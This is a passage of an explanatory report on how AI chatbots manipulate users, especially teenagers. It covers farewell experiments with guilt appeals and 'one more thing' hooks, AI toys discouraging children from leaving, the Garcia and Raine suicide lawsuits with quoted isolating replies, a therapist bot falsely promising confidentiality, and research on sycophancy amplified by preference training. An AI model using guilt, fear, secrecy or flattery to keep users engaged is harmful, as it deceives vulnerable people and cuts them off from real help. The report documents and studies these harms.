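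The multiple is so large mainly because the baseline is so small. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a plain goodbye, so at most 23% wrote anything. In absolute terms, the hook added 3.4 messages, 15 words and 82 seconds. The messages were short, about five words each, and the first was close to unavoidable, since Jessie's reply announced "one more thing" and people had to write back to find out what it was.

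The guilt appeal added an average of 26 seconds and less than one message. The average probably overstates its effect on most people. The times varied so widely (the standard deviation was 91 seconds) that many participants must have left almost at once while a few talked for several minutes.

Staying an extra 82 seconds after one goodbye would barely affect a teenager's sleep. It would matter more if it happened every evening, or if each extra message gave the chatbot another chance to keep them talking. One participant who tried to leave got further pleas, including "I fear being left alone again". But hooks that promise one more thing may also stop working once a user learns that it is seldom worth hearing, and a test with a single goodbye cannot show whether the effect grows or fades. For a company, an extra 82 seconds at each of a million goodbyes adds up to nearly 23,000 hours of use.

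The study's design limits how far its results apply to other conversations. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and some may not have wanted to leave, whereas the girl with the poem wants to sleep. That might make her harder to keep in the chat, though a month of evening chats might have the opposite effect. The comparison also favored the tactics, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while most of the other replies invite an answer. A harmless question such as "Doing anything nice later?" would probably have kept some people typing too, but the study did not include one. It also used only one sentence for each tactic, so the ranking may reflect those five sentences as much as the effects of guilt or curiosity in general.

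### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which checks whether a reply raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more stayed longer. Random assignment supports the first step, but the second is a correlation, so the method can suggest why people stayed but can't prove it.

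Curiosity explained the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of these effects, which matters to whether "manipulation" is the right word, because people who stayed for fun would have got something for their time. In a follow-up experiment, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

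The reply that begged the user not to leave lengthened conversations, but apparently not by making people feel guilty, since guilt did not explain any of the effects. The reply also seems to have made people less curious about what would come next, which offset some of the extra time they spent with Jessie.

The participants' messages suggest another reason. The authors read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, 50 for each of the five manipulative replies. A message could fall into several categories. About 43% of these participants replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% objected. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so much of the "engagement" consisted of people saying goodbye again.

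After the hook, everyone showed curiosity, typically with replies like "Sure what is it?" After the guilt appeal, only 2% were curious, while 54% were polite and 21% pushed back (one wrote "you're going to stop existing lol"). Restraint, in which Jessie supposedly grabbed the user's arm, drew the most complaints (33%), but 44% of users who received it still answered politely, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

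The questionnaire had no scale for politeness, so the mediation analysis could not detect it. Politeness may also be closer to guilt than the results imply. Someone who writes "You take care of yourself too" to a chatbot may be avoiding the slight discomfort of leaving abruptly, and would then have no guilt to report afterwards. On the pressure account, that would still be manipulation.

If politeness keeps people typing, knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not help them leave. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that almost all users realize they are talking to a machine, but their brains respond socially anyway.

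Noticing the tactic may be more useful. According to the newer abstract, which also appears in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate. De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at spotting the hook. Yet in the last of the 2025 experiments, people who read the hook on a page rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Perhaps people recognize it when asked to judge it in a survey but miss it during a chat. If so, telling teenagers about the "one more thing" trick might weaken it, though none of these studies tested that.

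### Guilt in a longer relationship

People have little reason to feel guilty about leaving Jessie after a 15-minute conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since guilt between people usually depends on existing closeness. In their next experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,160 American adults talked with the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes, then received either a plain goodbye or the hook. The hook worked equally well after both conversation lengths.

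This does not settle the question for guilt, because the researchers tested only the hook, which needs no relationship since a stranger can make someone curious. Even the longer conversations lasted only 15 minutes. The researchers say that guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations.

Some users probably become attached enough to a chatbot to feel bad about leaving it. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported something like grief, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study that found grief among some users after a companion's personality update.

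For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots when they were between 18 and 25, most of them for at least three months. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. Another had to swear every morning that she loved her companion, which would not accept her answer. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was wrong.

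In the worst case, a character on Character.AI begged a woman to stay and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end their relationship. She had chosen the character because it seemed like a gentleman, but another user had based it on a figure with a mental illness from a book she had not read. The threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

Some of these users understood what was happening. The woman with the morning ritual suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she also thought the companion might need company more than she did, and she in effect went along with the guilt trip.

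Long relationships can also make people weary of being needed. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user whose companion kept interrupting happy conversations with pleas not to abandon it. The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed the button that generates a different reply, but pressing the button felt bad too, as if it erased what she had said. This is clearly guilt, which the 15-minute experiment could not have produced.

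The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because they covered only sixteen people, who had answered advertisements on Reddit, Discord and RedNote. People who found it easy to leave a chatbot would have had less reason to volunteer, and there was no comparison group whose companions let them leave without pressure. But the interviews do make it unsafe to conclude from the Jessie experiment that guilt appeals are harmless. The guilt result is probably the least informative part of that experiment for a 14-year-old spending her thirtieth evening with the same character.

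### What the tactics cost companies

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a short exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona. The exchange ended with either one of the five manipulative replies or a neutral "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app, criticize it to others and hold the company responsible.

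The guilt appeal raised the average intention to quit from 46 to 70, the intention to criticize the app from 35 to 62, and agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit from 17 to 31. Only restraint drew worse reactions. The hook had no significant effect on any of these ratings. "You're leaving already?" had almost as little effect, though it made people slightly more inclined to hold the company liable.

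Guilt therefore seems to serve a company poorly, at least with new users, because it added the least time and caused nearly the most resentment. The hook added the most time, with no drawback for the company that the researchers could measure. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that apps should seriously consider whether to keep using the tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". Using only some of them would suit a company better than its users, because the company would keep the tactics that people don't complain about.

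Companies did not seem to be following such a plan at the time of the audit. Guilt appeals outnumbered hooks by 79 to 58, and characters grabbing the user's arm were nearly as common as hooks. A company that had carefully tested its goodbyes would be unlikely to choose that mixture. The models seem more likely to have been imitating clingy people in fiction, although the audit cannot establish the cause. If companies start testing their goodbyes, guilt appeals may disappear on their own and hooks may become more common. A rule that banned only guilt appeals at the end of a conversation would then miss hooks, the most effective tactic.

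These ratings are weak evidence of what users would do. The participants were judging one exchange with a product they had never used, and an attached user may react differently, as the woman who nearly kept Replika because of its farewell did. Some participants did express anger unprompted, though. After the Jessie experiment, one posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot clingy and possessive and compared it to former partners.

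### Toys that resist being put away

Toys were prompting children for attention long before language models existed. The Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized electronic pet from 1996, died if its owner neglected it. Karpas cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's observation that people wanted to look after such machines even when they knew the machines understood nothing.

Newer toys can ask users aloud to stay. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys with AI chatbots inside and talked with the three that worked. Two of the three sometimes discouraged the tester from leaving. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12.

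Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for a face, did the most to discourage users from leaving. When a tester asked "Can I go now?", it put on a scared expression, covered its face with its hands and proposed another activity. It replied to "I'm going to leave now" by saying it would stay as long as the user wanted. Asked how it would feel if the user left, it answered "very sad", though the question more or less invited a guilt appeal. When told that the user wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. The testers could not tell whether the manufacturer had intended this, and a speech-recognition error seems possible, but a five-year-old might well stay either way.

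Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, responded to one goodbye by saying "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggesting something fun to do together. When a tester asked to switch it off, it replied "Ah, already?" but also explained which button to press. At other times it said goodbye cheerfully. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear, answered "I have to go now" by reminding the user that it was there whenever they wanted to talk.

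Most of the tactics from the companion apps reappear here, including premature exit, guilt and ignoring the goodbye. Miko also rewards children with "gems" for each day they use it, and suggests activities that require a paid subscription even when the family doesn't have one.

These tests show what the toys can do, but not how often they do it or how children respond. The testers were adults, though they had set the user's age to five on Miko and Grok. Murray and colleagues quote striking replies without counting the ordinary ones. An audit like the one of companion apps, with 200 goodbyes per toy, would be cheap and put no child at risk.

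### An experiment on teenagers

None of the farewell experiments included anyone under 18, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents and long-term use among the subjects for future research. A first step would be to repeat the Jessie experiment with both teenagers and adults. This could show whether a hook is more likely to keep young people in the conversation, but it would provide little evidence about guilt, for the reason given earlier.

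A more useful experiment would remove the tactics. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion app and randomly give half of them a version that accepts the first goodbye, while the rest keep the existing version. Over two months, the researchers would record how long each teenager stayed after saying goodbye, and compare bedtimes, sleep and whether the teenagers felt they had stopped when they wanted to. The study would need both new users and teenagers who had talked to the same character for months. If guilt grows with the relationship, accepting the first goodbye should make more difference to the long-term users.

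Testing the guilt appeal on teenagers would take a manageable number of participants. Its effect on messages in adults was 0.43 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 85 teenagers in each group, or about 350 if the effect were half as large. Testing whether the effect differs between new and long-standing users would take roughly four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, so researchers would more or less need a company's cooperation, whether voluntary or required by law.

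No review board should let researchers introduce a lonely 13-year-old to a character that begs her not to leave, let alone one that threatens suicide, just to measure how long she stays. Testing a single mild attempt to keep teenagers chatting might be acceptable if their parents gave permission, the teenagers agreed, and the researchers screened out those at particular risk and explained the manipulation straight afterwards.

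The removal trial is easier to defend because it exposes nobody to more manipulation than the app already produces. One could still object that the comparison group would keep receiving guilt appeals that the researchers could switch off. The researchers could partly address this by giving that group the plain version after the first month, monitoring chats for signs of crisis, and stopping early if the difference turned out to be large. Teenagers would also have to be free to leave the study at any time, and should get a plain reply when they do.

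## Fear, secrecy and discouraging other sources of help

The farewell experiments did not test fear appeals, and most of the evidence on how fear persuades comes from research on health campaigns. The most detailed examples of chatbots frightening young people or cutting them off from others come from lawsuits.

A chatbot can make a user afraid for the chatbot itself, as the Character.AI character did when it threatened suicide if a woman left it. This resembles a guilt appeal, but the user fears something that has not happened yet and seems able to prevent it by staying.

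A chatbot can also make a user afraid that other people will reject or fail her. One example is the invented warning that Maya would turn the whole class against the 14-year-old by morning. The girl cannot easily check the warning, because it concerns what other teenagers think. She might also make it come true, since Maya may well take offence if the girl avoids her at school the next day.

Alarm about a danger in the outside world, such as a stalker, is usually easier to check and often justified, as with the carbon monoxide alarm. But a chatbot can also feed a false alarm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia and delusions.

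### How fear persuades

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is a widely used account of fear appeals. In this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it worries them enough, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. They tend to act if they believe both, and otherwise try to get rid of the fear, for instance by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. On this account, a poster about lung cancer should work better if it includes the number of a stop-smoking line.

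Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a milder message or none. At that size, the average person who received the frightening message would be more persuaded than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the threat, and when it asked them to do something once rather than repeatedly. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, although Witte's model predicts that they might when people see no way to avoid the threat.

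That effect is modest, and the research behind it predates today's chatbots and did not focus on teenagers. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can name the user's best friend and refer to last week's argument. This might make its warnings more frightening, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### When the chatbot offers itself as the way out

A stop-smoking poster sends its reader elsewhere for help, and the reader can find out whether that help works. A chatbot that tells a girl "They'll never understand you like I do, so stay and talk to me" makes the threat and also offers itself as the remedy. In Witte's terms, the remedy is about as easy as possible, because she only has to keep typing and may feel better within seconds.

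Talking to the chatbot doesn't settle things with Maya. Psychologists who treat anxiety have long held that avoiding a feared situation keeps the fear going, because the person never discovers that it would have turned out fine. If the girl spends her lunch break on her phone, she won't learn that Maya has forgotten the argument. The relief also gives her a reason to return to the chatbot the next time she worries, when it can frighten her again.

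This is an inference from research on anxiety and health messages, and no experiment has tested it on young chatbot users. Tannenbaum's finding that fear appeals are less effective at producing repeated behaviour counts somewhat against it. But a chatbot doesn't need a single appeal to create a habit, because it can ask the user to stay each night.

An honest warning can be just as frightening. Suppose the girl mentions that a man she met in a game wants photographs of her and has told her not to tell her parents. A chatbot should say that adults who exploit children often behave this way, that she should send nothing, and that she should tell her mother or a teacher today. The danger is real, the alarm is proportionate, and the advice sends her to someone who can help. The chatbot would also give the same advice even if that ended the conversation. This last test is useful for doubtful cases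 because a company could check whether its model's warnings direct users to other people or back to the app.

### Secrecy and isolation

A chatbot can more easily keep a young person afraid of other people if nobody else hears about it. A parent who learned of the forecast about Maya could point out that it was silly, and an older sister could say what happened after her own arguments. Encouraging secrecy therefore also keeps people from correcting the chatbot's other influences, including its flattery and guilt appeals.

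As Ambrose pointed out, some teenagers have good reason to keep things from their parents. The problem arises when a chatbot discourages a teenager from telling anyone at all, or disparages the people she might tell. It could respect her wish not to involve her parents and still suggest an aunt, a school counsellor or, if she is thinking of suicide, a crisis line such as 988 in the United States. Some new laws forbid chatbots to encourage minors to keep secrets.

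A chatbot can discourage a young person from seeking other help by promising confidentiality, comparing itself favourably with their family, or offering to listen when a friend would have brought in someone else to help. Such messages are more common than explicit instructions like "don't tell your mother". They are harder to detect than attempts to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, because each could be kind in another conversation.

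### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that month that when the boy wrote about suicide, the character told him not to talk like that and added, "I would die if I lost you." In one of its last messages, it asked him to "come home" to it.

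Both messages are ambiguous. The first discourages suicide, as a frightened friend might, but it also makes him responsible for the character's survival when he needed someone who could help him. The program may have produced "Come home" only as the next line of a romantic scene, without connecting it to what he had written earlier. Garcia alleged that the company had built a product that drew her son into a sexual and romantic relationship, pulled him away from his family and encouraged him to die.

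Other families also sued. According to a suit filed in Texas that December, a 17-year-old complained to a character about his parents' limits on his screen time. The character replied that it understood a little why some children kill their parents, and wrote, "I just have no hope for your parents." Of all the quoted messages, this one most openly turns a young person against his parents.

In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. A federal judge rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether the company was to blame. No jury will hear Garcia's evidence, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, according to *Character.ai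 files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

By then, the company had added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Those changes may have reduced the risk for later users, but they are not an admission that the earlier design caused a death.

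### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm Edelson PC, quotes many of his conversations with ChatGPT.

In one exchange, Adam said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It said it had "seen it all" and was still there. The reply isn't openly threatening, but it suggests that Adam's brother loved a version of him that was not quite real, which would give a depressed teenager reason to fear what would happen if his brother learned the truth. It also weakened one of the only two close relationships Adam had named.

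In another exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Adam was describing a way of getting help from his family, and the reply offered the chat as a substitute. Even if the reply was meant as an offer to listen, it should also have urged him to tell someone that night.

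The parents allege that this was the predictable result of OpenAI's choices. They say the company designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to create psychological dependency, with a lasting memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. They also point to an instruction that OpenAI introduced in May 2024. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss self-harm, but the new instruction told the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. The reply to Adam also used the word "space", though this does not prove that the instruction led to the reply.

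Edelson PC presents the instruction as a way to increase engagement. A more innocent reason for it is that a flat refusal could leave a suicidal teenager feeling rejected, with nobody else to talk to. The quoted replies fail because they leave out other people who could help, though the chatbot was probably not wrong to listen.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company calls the death a tragedy but argues that the full chats show ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also cites Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. An update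 that December noted that the family wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed.

The case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026, a judge joined it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI, some of which concern adults, despite the Raines' objection. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused them all until a trial judge took over. By August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his suicide.

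### What a transcript can show about cause

A complete transcript is unusually good evidence of what happened in a conversation, and investigators of most suicides have nothing comparable. The transcript records the exact words, their order and the time of each message. Investigators could use it to establish whether the chatbot or the user raised the subject of secrecy, how often the chatbot suggested turning to other people, and whether it dropped the suggestion when he resisted.

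Quotations in a lawsuit are a much weaker source, because each side chooses them. The hundred referrals that OpenAI cites and the isolating messages that the parents quote could all be in the same transcript. The parents say that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so a hundred referrals over seven months would be fewer than his chats on one such day. The number of referrals matters less than what ChatGPT wrote when he was considering whether to let his family find out.

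Even the full transcript could not show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. He might have told his brother, found similar material elsewhere, or told nobody. The transcript also leaves out most of his life, including conversations at home and anything he chose not to type. His parents report that after OpenAI relaxed its rules in February 2025, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The rule change could have caused this, but his depression may also have been getting worse for other reasons, leading him to write more often and more about self-harm.

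In California, plaintiffs in a case like Adam's generally have to show that the product was probably a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not clear OpenAI, since isolating messages may do the most harm to people already at risk. Those earlier thoughts do make it harder to tell how much difference the messages made. Comparisons across many users can help show whether chatbots do harm in general, but they cannot establish what happened in Adam's case.

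The transcripts are stronger evidence that ChatGPT manipulated Adam than that it caused his death. If ChatGPT wrote the line about his brother, it gave a lonely teenager a poor reason to rely on it over his family, which would be objectionable even if he were still alive.

### The states' suits

State governments can avoid much of the difficulty of proving cause by suing under consumer protection laws. A state can then argue that a company misled parents about its product's safety, without proving that a particular message caused a particular death. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, relied largely on such laws when he sued Character.AI in January 2026. He accused the company of drawing children into revealing private thoughts and then manipulating them, with results that included self-harm and isolation.

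Eight states took the same approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. All nine suits are in separate state courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

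A state that wins such a case will have shown that a company's promises were false or its practices unfair. A win could change how companies design and advertise chatbots, but it would add little evidence about how isolating messages affect teenagers.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini.

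A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private suits against a company. States can still enforce their consumer laws, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of the seller's old debts, so any family that has not settled may have to share the proceeds with other creditors.

The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $24.7 million in cash for the app, the models and the users' accounts and chats. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology, but not the chats, for $20 million. Neither sale is final until a judge approves it, and the hearing is due to begin on 7 December.

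The chats included in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale have caused the most concern. They belong to about 21 million American accounts, more than two million of them minors'. The News International reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the sale and asked that the buyer remain bound by Character.AI's privacy commitments. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had cited a test by two consumer groups in an earlier notice to the court. In that test, a Character.AI "therapist" promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had the right to collect the data.

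A therapist chatbot on Character.AI falsely promised that its conversations were confidential, though the company kept them. A promise of secrecy can manipulate someone without any threat, because people will say more in a conversation they believe is confidential. Character.AI's users can still delete their accounts, but a teenager who confided in one of its therapist chatbots may not know that the conversation is for sale.

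## Excessive praise and agreement

Flattery is easier to accept than guilt or fear because it is pleasant. Almost everyone who is told that their poem is exceptional wants to believe it, while a girl who is warned that her whole class will turn against her hopes the warning is wrong.

Sycophancy includes agreement as well as praise. If the 14-year-old describes her argument with Maya and the chatbot, with only her account to go on, replies that Maya was entirely to blame, it flatters the girl without praising anything she made. Researchers call this social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions or self-image whether or not that is warranted.

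### How training can produce flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, which normally comes next, raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. Raters cannot judge every possible reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, called a reward, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

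Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. The chance is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2.

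For illustration, suppose that two replies to a poem are equally accurate, but one also flatters the poet. Raters mildly prefer the flattering reply, choosing it 60% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The next step magnifies it. Developers don't let the chatbot pursue reward without limit, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, and a weight sets how much the penalty counts. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

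new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, its odds of flattering the poet were 1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot flatters the poet 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred the flattering reply. With a weight of 1, the odds would have been 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' preferences.

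Real training only approximates this ideal, and raters care about more than flattery. If the flattering reply were also less accurate, and raters noticed, it could earn a lower reward and training would make it rarer. The result also depends on the starting odds. A model that began with odds of 1 to 1,000 would still flatter only about 5% of the time after the same training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, preference training increases a behaviour exactly when it tends to occur in replies with higher rewards, with the highest rewards counting most. In their tests, replies that agreed with users' false beliefs often earned higher rewards than replies that didn't.

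They also propose deducting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep sycophancy from rising during this stage. In the example, deducting 0.41 would bring the odds back to 1 to 1. But this would not remove any flattery that the model had already learned.

Most sycophancy may appear before preference training. To find out when it appears, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, Tülu 3, echoed users' stated opinions 72% of the time before fine-tuning, 85% after it and 92% after preference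 training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* therefore places more responsibility on the developers who choose the sample conversations than on the raters. The raters may still share some responsibility, because developers often generate sample conversations with older chatbots that have also had preference training. Human choices are also less one-sided than the example suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these choices and found that people preferred somewhat more validating replies on average, but ties were common and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

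These findings are consistent with each other if a model learns to flatter in the early stages of training and preference training can then increase the flattery, by an amount that depends on the raters and the settings. Unlike a popular product, the three small models also had no feedback from their own users. In 2025, OpenAI found that such feedback could matter a lot.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

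On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of its flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea and support even for delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had restored an earlier version.

OpenAI had wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive. According to its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it taught models partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on those ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly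 off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

The girl might give a thumbs-up to "Maya was completely out of line" on Tuesday night and regret the advice on Friday, but nothing would prompt her to go back and change the rating. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, it also said that personality problems should in future be enough to block a launch. OpenAI admitted in the same passage that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

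### How sycophantic models are now

The GPT-4o update was unusually sycophantic, but ordinary models flatter users too. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

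Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the previous version, but it had reservations about "wet blanket" responses, which go too far the other way. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on two new models, included the company's first tests of behaviour specifically towards under-18s. The tests cover six subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, but not flattery, so a model could pass them all and still praise teenagers excessively.

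Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one widely used test, cites an experiment in which just asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46% of the time on average. It also cites a study in which models' sycophancy scores changed substantially when users phrased the same idea as a question instead of a statement. A teenager who asks "Was I unfair to Maya?" may therefore get better advice than one who writes "I wasn't unfair to Maya."

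### Flattering advice about an argument

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports an audit and three experiments on social sycophancy. The audit covered 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

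The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an online post by someone who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o answered that the poster's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

The paper's best-known figure is that models affirm users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the paper's results on three sets of questions. The choice of Reddit posts also makes people look as strict as possible, since the researchers used only posts where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so much more often.

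The experiments tested how such advice affected 2,405 Americans with an average age of 38. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed an argument from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated, on 7-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

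| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattering advice on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a full point on a 7-point scale is a lot for one short chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

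Cheng and colleagues had released two of the experiments in October 2025. In the one they added for *Science*, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. A friendly, humanlike tone made no difference to that judgement either. The proposed notices described earlier, saying "this is an AI", would therefore not help much here. Nor would the flat, impersonal default that JCOTS and ARI favour, unless the chatbot also stopped agreeing with everyone.

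The researchers acknowledge an important weakness in the comparison. Every participant received either support or disapproval, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The difference may have arisen because flattery made people stubborn or because disapproval made them contrite.

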